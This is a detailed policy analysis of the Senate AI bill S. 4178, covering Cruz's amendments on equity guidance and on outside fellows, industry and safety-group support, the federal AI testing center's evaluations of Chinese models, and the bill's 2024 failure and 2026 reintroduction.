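The other four concepts were new and would have had much more effect. They concern disparate impact, which means that a rule or system disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Federal agencies could not have encouraged the ideas that:

- developers should design AI systems in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts
- developers or users should modify input data to prevent disparate impacts
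- companies should assess a system's disparate impact or effect on equity before using it
- agencies should review input data to ensure that it fits their view of bias or misinformation and does not contradict the government's positions

The language on equitable design and advance assessments in Cruz 4 closely resembles the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022 as nonbinding guidance. The Blueprint also recommended that systems be "designed in an equitable way" and undergo equity assessments and testing for disparities before use. The amendment reads like a ban on those recommendations.

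The ban covered protected classes such as race, sex and religion, as well as any "other societal classification," which the bill did not define. If a speech recognition system often misunderstood people with rural accents, an agency that recommended retraining it on more rural voices might have violated the ban.

The directive also had to prohibit any guidance that "includes" one of the listed policies. Under a literal reading, a single recommendation on equity could have made a whole document unlawful, even if the rest was about cybersecurity. Agencies could have deleted such recommendations, but they would have had to search their existing guidance for them.

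The provision on reviewing data joined the two purposes of the review with "and," so it would have applied only if an agency was checking for both its own view of bias and agreement with the government. It probably would not have stopped a health agency from checking whether a diagnostic system's data included enough women, because the agency would not have been looking for political agreement.

### NIST's advice to a bank

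Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The model approves 600 from one group and 420 from the other, so the second group's approval rate is 70 percent of the first group's. In employment, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 80 percent as a reason to look more closely. Lending has no such fixed threshold, but a gap this large would concern a careful bank.

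The gap alone does not show that the bank broke the law. In a disparate impact case, the bank can defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The question is then whether another model would meet that need with less harm to the group.

The bank might discover that its model relies heavily on how long applicants have lived at their current address. A version without that information approves 590 people from the first group and 500 from the second, a ratio of about 85 percent, with almost no change in the expected default rate. The bank would probably want to know about that version, which it can find only by testing.

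NIST could have published advice for banks in this position. Section 304 would have affected each part of it differently.

| Advice from NIST | Likely result under section 304 |
|---|---|
| Test the model for disparate impact before using it | Prohibited |
| Change the training data to reduce the gap | Prohibited |
| Choose the design with the smaller gap | Prohibited if the purpose is to prevent disparate impact |
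| Check whether the model predicts repayment accurately | Allowed |
| Do not reject applicants because of their race | Allowed |
| A formula for comparing approval rates, without advice to use it | Unclear |

The wording is unclear because publishing a method can amount to encouraging its use. A cautious NIST lawyer would probably have advised leaving the method out.

The bank could still have run the test, since section 304 put no duties on companies. But federal regulators at the time interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to cover disparate impact, so the bank could have been liable for a problem that NIST was not allowed to suggest testing for.

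Executive Order 14110 contained a provision very close to this example. It encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to require the companies they regulated to check their lending models for bias, where possible. The directive in Section 304 would have prohibited such a requirement, at least if it covered independent agencies. Its coverage could have been disputed because the section did not define "Federal agency."

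### The case for Cruz 4

No Republican defended the amendment during the markup, but Cruz gave some idea of the reasons for it. While arguing for Cruz 1, he called it extraordinary that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation and the "exacerbation of historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks. In his opening statement, he mocked the idea that government and large technology companies had to protect "us rubes who can't be trusted."

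A fuller defense would start from the disagreement over what fairness means. Some hold that a fair system treats similar people the same way, while others hold that it should also avoid large differences in results between groups. If an agency adopts the second view in its guidance, companies may feel pressure to equalize results even where the groups differ in ways that matter to the decision. A bank might then approve loans that borrowers cannot repay, or quietly use race to close the gap.

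Companies can also overcorrect. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense. The government had not required the tuning, but the incident made it easier to believe that well-meant advice on diversity could make AI systems less accurate.

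The defense of Cruz's amendment is strongest for the provision on reviewing data. Federal officials should not decide which political opinions an AI model can learn from, and many Democrats would agree. The defense is much weaker for impact assessments. A bank can measure a gap in results between groups without promising to close it, and it needs the measurement to find out whether the gap reflects real differences in risk or a mistake in the model. Cruz could have banned guidance that pressed companies to equalize results and still let agencies recommend testing.

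### The objections and civil rights law

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint at the White House, wrote that the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill. He added that it "guts the AI EO, the OMB guidance and any future action" by the federal government on AI, IT Brew reported. Nik Marda, another former Biden official, also objected.

Venkatasubramanian was right about the guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In March 2024, OMB told agencies to look for unfair disparities between groups in AI systems that affected people's rights, and to reduce any they found. Section 304 would have prohibited much of this work.

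The rest of the criticism was overstated. Section 304 would not have affected Executive Order 14110's provisions on reports on the largest AI models, biological security and the recruitment of AI experts. Future federal work on cyberattacks or weapons could also have continued. The amendment would not have destroyed the rest of S. 4178 either, because the substitute had already removed the requirement to test foundation models for bias. The institute and the testbeds could have operated much as the reported text described.

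Section 304 would not have repealed or amended any civil rights statute, although the most serious charge against it is that it would have undone civil rights law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 expressly covers disparate impact in employment, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it in housing. People harmed by a biased hiring or rental system could still have sued. Courts are also reluctant to treat a new law as repealing an old one unless Congress makes that clear.

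But section 304 could have made those laws much harder for the government to enforce. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published advice on checking whether AI hiring tools disproportionately rejected applicants from protected groups. The directive would have prohibited that advice. It might also have restricted settlements. If the commission sued an employer over a hiring system, it would normally want the employer to correct and retest the system, but the employer could have argued that agencies could no longer require this.

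The amendment also conflicted with Section 22A of the NIST Act, which directs the agency to address fairness and bias in its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST could have tried to follow both by discussing bias in general terms and recommending very little. Companies defending themselves under Colorado's AI law could then have cited a framework that no longer advised them to look for disparate impact.

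Congress often includes a short exception stating that a provision does not limit the enforcement of other laws. Such an exception would have prevented most of these problems, but section 304 does not have one. The section also has no end date.

The directive's strictness would have depended partly on the president. Biden, who had signed the order Cruz was attacking, could have interpreted "disparate impact" narrowly and allowed as much testing as the wording permitted, while a president who agreed with Cruz could have applied the ban to any mention of equity. The section had no penalty for an agency that ignored the directive.

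Trump later pursued many of the same aims without the bill. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. That July his administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. In a separate order that month, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality." To apply those principles, officials must judge whether a model is biased, which is close to the kind of government review that Cruz 4 opposed.

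A later president can reverse these measures, but section 304 would have bound every administration until Congress repealed it.

### The majority's plan to fix the text

The committee's Democratic majority did not defend section 304. A spokesperson told FedScoop, in a statement that IT Brew quoted, that Cantwell had accepted the amendment rather than give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress," and had done so "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation."

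Delay alone is not a very convincing reason. Cruz had already used the markup as a platform, and each of his three roll calls took only about six minutes, including debate. One more would not have taken much of the committee's time, even with 33 bills on the agenda.

The majority may have worried more that a debate on race would weaken the bill's Republican support. Several of the committee's Democrats were also seeking reelection that November in competitive states, including Jon Tester of Montana and Jacky Rosen of Nevada. If they had voted on the record against a list that began by condemning racial superiority, their opponents could easily have used the vote in campaign advertisements. The spokesperson did not give this as a reason, but it would explain why the majority preferred to accept text it disliked.

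Senators often revise a committee's text before a floor vote, so the plan was plausible. But leaders usually pass a bill of this kind by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Removing section 304, which Cruz had already won, would have given him another reason to object, and a Democrat might have objected if it stayed. It would have been easier to defeat the amendment in committee, where 14 votes were enough.

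Section 304 was still in the text when Cantwell reported the bill, two weeks before the Congress ended. The spokesperson's statement is the majority's only known explanation of Cruz 4.

### Certifications and audits for outside staff

Section 305, the text of Cruz 5, applied to people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before such a person did any AI work under the bill, the person and the agency head both had to sign a certification that the person would not perform "inherently governmental functions." These are tasks that only government employees should do, such as setting policy or awarding contracts.

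The agency then had 30 days to send copies to OMB and to the leaders of both parties on four congressional committees. Each year the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would have audited its use of outside staff. The audit had to cover:

- how many there were and what they did
- who paid them
- what legal authority the agency had used to bring them in
- whether everyone had followed the certification rules

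The concern behind this resembled Cruz's complaint about former AI company employees in government. Privately funded fellows had become controversial in the autumn of 2023. That October, Politico reported that the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Supporters of the fellowships replied that the government badly needed technical help and that the funders did not control what fellows did.

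Congress can reasonably ask who pays the people who work on federal AI policy, because a fellow who writes the first draft of a document can influence it without signing it. Section 305 did not ban private funding, and the requirement to identify the payer would have let Congress look for conflicts of interest without driving every fellow away.

But section 305 addressed only part of the problem Cruz had described. It applied to agencies alone, so it would not have covered fellows in Congress. It also would not have covered anyone who moved from an AI company into an ordinary federal job.

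Its definition of a "temporary fellow" also included contractors, consultants and "any other person performing work for the agency" who was not a federal employee. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Oak Ridge, and most of the scientists there are not federal employees. If NIST and the Energy Department had asked 40 of these scientists to test a model for biological risks, the secretary of energy might have had to sign 40 certifications, unless the secretary could delegate the job.

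NIST would have had a similar problem. It relies on many guest researchers and other outside scientists, whom section 303 of the same bill calls "NIST associates." The foundation that Young 1 created was partly meant to bring in more outside talent with private money. Cruz 5 would have added paperwork for each person who came to work on AI under the bill.

The signatures would have taken little work, but waiting for them could have been a bigger problem. Nobody could start work until the head of the agency had signed, and the institute's value depended partly on testing new models quickly. Some researchers might also have hesitated to have their names sent to eight members of Congress during a partisan argument over AI. Experts with good offers from AI companies could easily have decided that a short government project was not worth the trouble.

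Section 305 would not have applied to the 30 experts that the bill allowed NIST to hire specially, because they would have been federal employees. The section would therefore have given agencies a reason to hire experts directly, which Cruz might have counted in its favor. But NIST often needs a specialist for only a few months, and a permanent job doesn't suit such short projects. Limiting the section to people whose salaries came from a private organization would have kept the useful disclosure and spared the national laboratories most of the burden.

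## What companies and AI safety groups supported and wanted changed

Many of the bill's outside supporters had announced their support before the committee adopted Cruz's two amendments. On July 29, 2024, two days before the markup, more than 45 companies, universities and nonprofits sent Congress a letter asking it to write the AI Safety Institute into law. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organized the letter. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed it, as Gastfriend announced in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (2024), and so did several groups that work on catastrophic risks from AI.

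The letter asked for a law authorizing the institute but did not mention S. 4178, the Cantwell-Young bill. The Senate Commerce Committee majority's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* still presented the letter as a call to pass the bill. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, also reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it. OpenAI did back S. 4178 by name that week, according to Watson (2024), *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation*, but Meta's and Microsoft's signatures show only that they wanted Congress to authorize the institute.

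In a second, more specific letter on October 21, ITI and ARI (2024) named both S. 4178 and a House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and asked congressional leaders to agree on final legislation before the Congress ended. The 66 signers included Anthropic and Google, which had not signed in July. They did not mention Cruz's ban on equity policies. Because they were asking the two chambers to agree on a final law, signing did not commit a company to either bill's text.

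### Why companies wanted the institute

The July signers argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because they worried about the risks of using it. One signer, the Federation of American Scientists (2024), thought the institute was particularly important for companies outside the technology industry that lack the means to design their own tests. Signers from outside that industry included the National Retail Federation and the audience measurement company Nielsen. A retailer choosing between two AI systems would like to compare them on the same test. TechNet, a network of technology executives, cited the institute's work on standardized metrics when it backed both bills.

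Large developers can write their own tests, so common tests are a weaker explanation for their support. They may have preferred voluntary rules to compulsory ones. Watson suggested that OpenAI was earning goodwill with lawmakers and a voice in later debates on regulation. The company's choice of bills is better evidence of its motives. It endorsed three that week, and none of them put safety duties on AI developers. The Thune-Klobuchar bill would have imposed such duties and was on the same committee agenda, but it was not among the three. Three weeks after the markup, OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The company argued that the federal government should set such rules.

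In October the companies asked Congress to provide resources for an institute that did "pre-deployment testing and evaluation." This request went beyond S. 4178, because section 22B did not mention tests before release or authorize a sum of money. A wish to avoid regulation does not fully explain the request, since companies that wanted only a harmless alternative to regulation could have asked for an office that published advice. The companies may have expected a government test to reassure their customers or to weaken the case for state laws.

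Some supporters kept backing the bill after it lost provisions they had praised. The Center for Data Innovation's *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), sent a week after the bill's introduction, welcomed its provisions for an institute director, joint research with other countries and sharing data on AI incidents with allies. The substitute dropped all three requirements, but the center still signed the October letter. It probably cared more about having a permanent institute than about these details, as may many companies on the list.

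### The safety groups' support

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, supported S. 4178 on the day of the markup. In the group's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe said that four AI bills, including S. 4178 and the stricter Thune-Klobuchar bill, together added "necessary safeguards without hindering innovation." The group described S. 4178 more modestly, as a source of standards, metrics and evaluation tools. Its support therefore does not show that it thought voluntary testing was enough.

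The Future of Life Institute signed the July letter but not the October one. In November 2024 it compared S. 4178 with the House bill and found serious faults in both. That month it also joined the Center for AI Policy and nine other groups in a letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), asking Congress to finish the AI bills that committees had already approved. It therefore wanted Congress to improve S. 4178 and pass it.

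| Subject | House bill | S. 4178 | Future of Life Institute's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Help others develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | House bill broader and more focused on safety |
| Leader | Head of NIST or a designee | No separate director | Senate bill's silence could hinder decisions |
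| Testing | Conduct evaluations, including through red-teaming | Assess AI systems and support red-teaming | Both too indirect |
| Testbed program | None | Yes | An important advantage of the Senate bill |
| Authorized funding | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | No amount | Even $10 million seemed insufficient |
| Reports to Congress | The whole center, including its budget | The testbeds and the consortium's contributions | House bill better on the center's work and budget |
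| Using a company's information to regulate it | Banned | Not banned | House ban "highly risky" |
| End date | Six years | Seven years, for the testbeds only | House limit more restrictive |

The group preferred the Senate bill in some respects, mainly because of its testbeds. It liked that the testbeds were independent of companies and that officials could add new threats to the list of things to test. It also hoped the program would encourage independent testing organizations.

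Its objection to the mission is sound. The House bill would have made safety part of the center's purpose, while the Senate committee had removed the word "safety" from nearly all of section 22B. The House bill would also have required its center to help federal agencies reduce AI risks, a task that S. 4178 did not give the institute.

The group wanted the institute to run its own tests, including red-teaming, because companies might lack the government's resources and expertise. It judged the Senate's wording more comprehensive, but the House text was closer to what it wanted. The House center would have been "conducting" evaluations, expressly including red-teaming, while the Senate's institute would only have been "supporting" red-teaming.

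The bills differed less on leadership than the comparison suggests. S. 4178 gave the institute's duties to the head of NIST, and the House bill would have put the same official in charge, with the option of choosing someone else. Requiring a full-time director, as S. 4178 did when introduced, would have answered the objection better than either arrangement.

The Senate bill limited NIST as a whole to 30 specially hired experts. The group also misread this as a limit on the institute's entire staff, which it called extremely restrictive.

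The objection about money was fair, though the House bill's $10 million would still have needed an appropriation. By November 2026 the center had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It received this without either bill, and the House bill would have authorized the same amount for 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups had treated funding as a separate problem and asked Congress in April 2024 to fully fund NIST's AI work.

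### Access without a law

Companies and safety groups agreed that the institute was useful but disagreed about how much it could do without regulatory power. The Future of Life Institute expected dependence on voluntary cooperation to limit what either bill could achieve, while the July signers counted NIST's lack of regulatory power among its strengths. It is unclear whether such an institute, with little money, can find a serious danger early enough for someone to act on it.

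The U.S. AI Safety Institute has had better access to American models than a skeptic might have predicted in 2024. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed that August were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST announced that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

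In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with weaker safeguards or none, so filters were less likely to hide what a model could do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

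Those arrangements show that the companies could let the government test their models without S. 4178, but not whether each company submitted every important model or how long the testers had before release. S. 4178 would have given the national laboratories a much larger role than anything in these agreements, so the agreements cannot show how the bill's testbeds would have worked.

### What the published evaluations found

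The center's detailed public evaluations since 2025 have mostly been of Chinese models, which it can test without the developer's help once they are publicly available. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such evaluations. In 2025 it found that several DeepSeek models performed worse than the best American ones, NIST reported. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. According to NIST, Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

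The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is a better example of what an independent tester can add. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. The center used nine benchmarks, some of them not public, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

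| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 32% | 71% |
| Translating programs into other programming languages (not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| A mathematics competition | 97% | 100% |

To combine the results, the center treated tasks like exam questions, giving each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On NIST's published scale, DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

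The center chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick tests that DeepSeek did badly on. It also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, an unwelcome result for an agency charged with promoting American leadership. But the evaluation measured how far ahead the United States was, and a model eight months behind can still be dangerous.

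In July 2026, the center and the British institute tested Kimi K3 more directly for dangerous abilities. One part of the test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi never took full control of a target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi scored 32 percent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that the center had assessed in June, which scored 24 percent.

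The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had left a path open, so a real company would usually be harder to attack. Still, the testers concluded that Kimi could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

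The Kimi K3 case is the best public evidence on timing. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27. The testers published their results on July 23. After the weights were released, anyone could download the model and nobody could withdraw it. The results gave defenders a useful warning, but the public already had access to the model. A stricter American law would not easily have helped, because Moonshot is a Chinese company.

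The public record on American models is much thinner. Every model that NIST lists as the subject of an evaluation since 2025 is Chinese. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. That description is too broad, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, as well as guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and a new draft guideline open for comment until February 2027.

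American models appear in these reports as comparisons. In the Kimi K3 test, for instance, the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is valuable, but it does not tell outsiders what the center found in its tests before release. NIST says its agreements lead to voluntary improvements in products, but its announcement does not describe any. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell from these publications whether the center caught a serious danger and persuaded a company to fix it, or found nothing important.

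### Closer to the White House

The newest arrangements have made the center's position less certain. In August the White House finalized the voluntary review process created by Trump's June 2026 order, but it had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check when a company is supposed to hand over a model or what happens if a test goes badly.

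The administration has again renamed the center, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still relies on voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, according to a summary in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared officials might change or suppress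 findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the center might gain influence and perhaps money.

Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director. The Future of Life Institute was right to worry about leadership in 2024, but this arrangement would have satisfied both bills.

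S. 4178 would have kept the institute inside NIST, but it would not have required the institute to publish its findings or stopped the White House from recruiting its staff. The bill might have affected these arrangements mainly through the confidentiality clause in section 22B, which let only the company and the institute see material the company marked as confidential. Experts from across the government may take part in evaluations under the 2026 agreements, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted when it asked for a national security exception. The clause could have made that cooperation depend on each company's consent. It would also have given staff at the NIST institute a legal reason to refuse White House requests for a company's secrets.

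## Why the bill never reached a floor vote and what returned in 2026

After the committee approved S. 4178 on July 31, 2024, the sponsors had five months to get it through both chambers before the 118th Congress ended and its unfinished bills expired. Supporters hoped to add it to a larger bill that Congress had to pass. A few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, objected, and after the November election their party had good reason to wait until it controlled the Senate.

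### The routes to a vote

Schumer, as majority leader, could have scheduled the bill for debate. If any senator resists, the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, and it may have to do this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Each round can take several days, and leaders rarely spend that long on a bill of this size.

Smaller bills usually pass by unanimous consent. Party leaders ask all 100 senators whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes within seconds. One senator can block this, often by privately warning their party's leader, which is called a hold. The majority leader can still schedule a debate on the bill, but late in a session there may be no time for one.

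The sponsors' best chance was the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s. Leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees negotiate its final text in private, and each chamber then votes on the whole package. If they had added S. 4178 to that text, it would not have needed its own vote or a place on the Senate's calendar.

In September, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Roger Wicker, the two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, prepared for those negotiations by filing a package of 93 amendments. According to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), the package had the support of both parties, the Senate's leaders and the committees responsible for each subject. Wicker was a cosponsor of S. 4178, so the bill had a supporter in the negotiations. But the Commerce Committee was responsible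 for NIST, and Cruz was the committee's senior Republican. If the negotiators wanted the same agreement for S. 4178, Cruz could have kept it out without a vote or a hold.

### August to December 2024

The day after the markup, Schumer told the Senate that it was making important progress on AI legislation, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. That fall he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, discussed attaching a package of AI bills to the defense bill or a year-end spending bill, as the National Association of Counties reported in *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*.

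The plan initially survived the election. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that in the final weeks of the Congress, members of both parties in both chambers were optimistic about making the institute permanent, Republicans most of all. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, so anyone who wanted to keep the institute had a reason to hurry.

The talks had collapsed by the first week of December. Negotiators released the final defense bill on December 7 with few AI provisions and without the package that Johnson and Schumer had discussed, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). A few days later, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, Schumer complained that after the election Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations." He added that he was still talking to Johnson.

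Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 on December 18, and it went onto the Senate's calendar as No. 725, which made it eligible for a vote but did not schedule one. The Senate also passed the defense bill on December 18, by 85 to 14, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA*.

The last realistic way to pass S. 4178 was to attach it to a year-end spending bill. Congressional leaders had agreed on a 1,547-page bill that would fund the government until March and enact many unrelated measures. The Washington Times (2024) reported on December 19 that House Republicans had abandoned it after Trump demanded a smaller one. That left little room for an AI bill. On December 20, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called that day the last of the Congress, in the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2024). The Congress formally ended on January 3,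 2025, when S. 4178 expired.

Cantwell took more than four months to report the bill, but the delay probably hurt its chances less than it might seem. The defense negotiators could have used the text at any time, and the Senate can agree by unanimous consent to take up a bill that is still in committee. Chairs often report approved bills at the end of a Congress to put the final text on record, even if they no longer expect a vote.

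### What stopped the bill

The best direct evidence concerns Cruz. On December 12, Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that lawmakers had hoped to add several AI measures, including S. 4178, to must-pass legislation, but Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans had prevented it. Cruz saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2026, Axios again attributed its absence from the defense bill to this group. Neither article names the other Republicans or reports a formal hold on S. 4178.

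The December article also makes Cruz look more isolated than he was. It says that no other senator supported his proposal to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. But the committee never voted on that proposal, and every Republican who voted on a simpler amendment voted to rescind the order. Young told Axios that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the policy. Cruz had raised several at the markup, although his strongest were about the order.

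The election probably made the objections much harder to overcome. From January, Republicans would control the Senate and the White House, and Cruz would chair the Commerce Committee, so a Republican who wanted a different bill only had to wait a month. Schumer blamed the election, and NACo also found that key lawmakers had decided to leave the matter to the new Congress and administration. Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, and his complaint was about the AI negotiations as a whole. Still, the timing is consistent with his explanation, since Republicans were optimistic in the weeks after the election and the talks had ended by early December.

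Lack of time is a weaker explanation, and it rests on inference. The committee had lost thirteen weeks before the markup, and the August recess and fall campaign took up much of the remaining time, making a full Senate floor debate unlikely. But a bill can pass by unanimous consent in almost no time if no senator objects, so the sponsors needed agreement more than floor time. The Senate used unanimous consent that year to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. It also passed Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act without a roll call on December 3, four months after the committee approved that bill at the same markup as S. 4178.

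Leaders' priorities also mattered, though it is hard to tell how much. Schumer had cosponsored S. 4178 and could have tried to force a debate, but he used much of the Senate's remaining time to confirm Biden's judges, who would have had no chance after January. A bill that Congress could pass in a later year was bound to be a lower priority.

During a dispute over an unrelated bill on antisemitism, Johnson said the defense bill would be "strictly limited to matters pertaining to national security," according to Jewish Insider's *How the Antisemitism Awareness Act fell apart* (2024). The final text did not follow that rule closely, because it authorized up to $500 million for regional technology hubs, an economic development program. S. 4178, which included tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, was at least as relevant to national security as the hubs. The negotiators also left out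 bills on quantum research and on computing power for AI researchers, so they did not single out the institute.

The dispute over section 304, the ban on equity policies, could plausibly have hindered unanimous consent, but neither Axios nor Schumer cited it as a reason for the failure. In the defense negotiations, Democrats could have started from the July substitute, which never contained the ban.

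There is similarly little evidence that differences with the House bill kept the Senate bill from a floor vote. The House bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), and given it a different legal basis and mission from those in the Senate bill. Congress routinely settles such differences, and companies had asked it to do so in October. The House version might have been easier for some Republicans to accept because it did not use the name "AI Safety Institute."

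### The institute without a law

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but that did not close the institute. In June, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios described this as part of the administration's move away from AI safety toward rapid growth of the technology. The center was to be industry's main government contact for AI testing and joint research.

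Testing largely continued under the new name. Lutnick assigned the center to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and by mid-2026 it had testing agreements with more developers than the original institute had. By late 2026 the administration had renamed the center again and was planning to move senior officials to the White House.

If Congress had enacted the reported text in December 2024, the most visible difference would have been the institute's name. Lutnick could not have removed "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" from the law, although he might have used another name in public. Trump did something similar in September 2025, when he ordered officials to use "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Defense Department without changing its legal name.

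The bill would have required the administration to keep the institute open, which the administration did anyway. The required consultation with the consortium and reports to Congress would have made neglect of the institute easier to see, but they would not have protected its budget or its leaders.

The testbeds would probably have made the biggest practical difference. NIST and the Energy Department would have had until about December 2025 to start the program, and its priorities would have included cyberattacks and biological weapons. The law would have required even a reluctant administration to start the program, though the administration could have kept it small.

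If Congress had enacted the reported text unchanged, section 304 would have become law along with the institute. Someone who cared about both the institute and tests for discrimination could reasonably have preferred that the bill fail in that form.

### What the sponsors changed in 2026

In December 2024, Senator Todd Young offered to "call it something else" and edit the bill to meet anyone's concerns. On February 26, 2026, he introduced S. 3952 with Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper. Republicans by then controlled the Senate, so Young was the lead sponsor and Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Young's office said the new version reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the center's "pro-innovation rebranding."

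The sponsors built the bill from the reported text and kept the substance of seven of the nine amendments the committee had adopted. They dropped Cruz's ban on equity policies and Young's own proposal for a foundation.

| Subject | 2024 reported text | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation |
| Mission | Help others develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Same |
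| Listed functions | 7 | 17 |
| Aim of best practices | "Reliable and secure" AI | "Secure" AI |
| Red-teaming | Support it | Same |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | A priority for the testbeds | Also a function of the center |
| Testbed program | Run jointly by NIST and the Energy Department for up to seven years | Same, with a hackathon to find security flaws |
| Voluntary tests of foundation models | Required, with no specified content | Same |
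| Confidential material | Access limited to the company and the institute, or NIST for the testbeds | Same, with the center in place of the institute |
| International coalitions | Promote US standards; exclude China until it meets a trade condition | Same, with added work against foreign adversaries |
| Money | No sum for the institute; up to $1.25 million a year for a NIST foundation | No sum for the center; no foundation |
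| Section 304, on equity policies | Included | Removed |
| Section 305, on outside staff | Included | Kept as section 303 |

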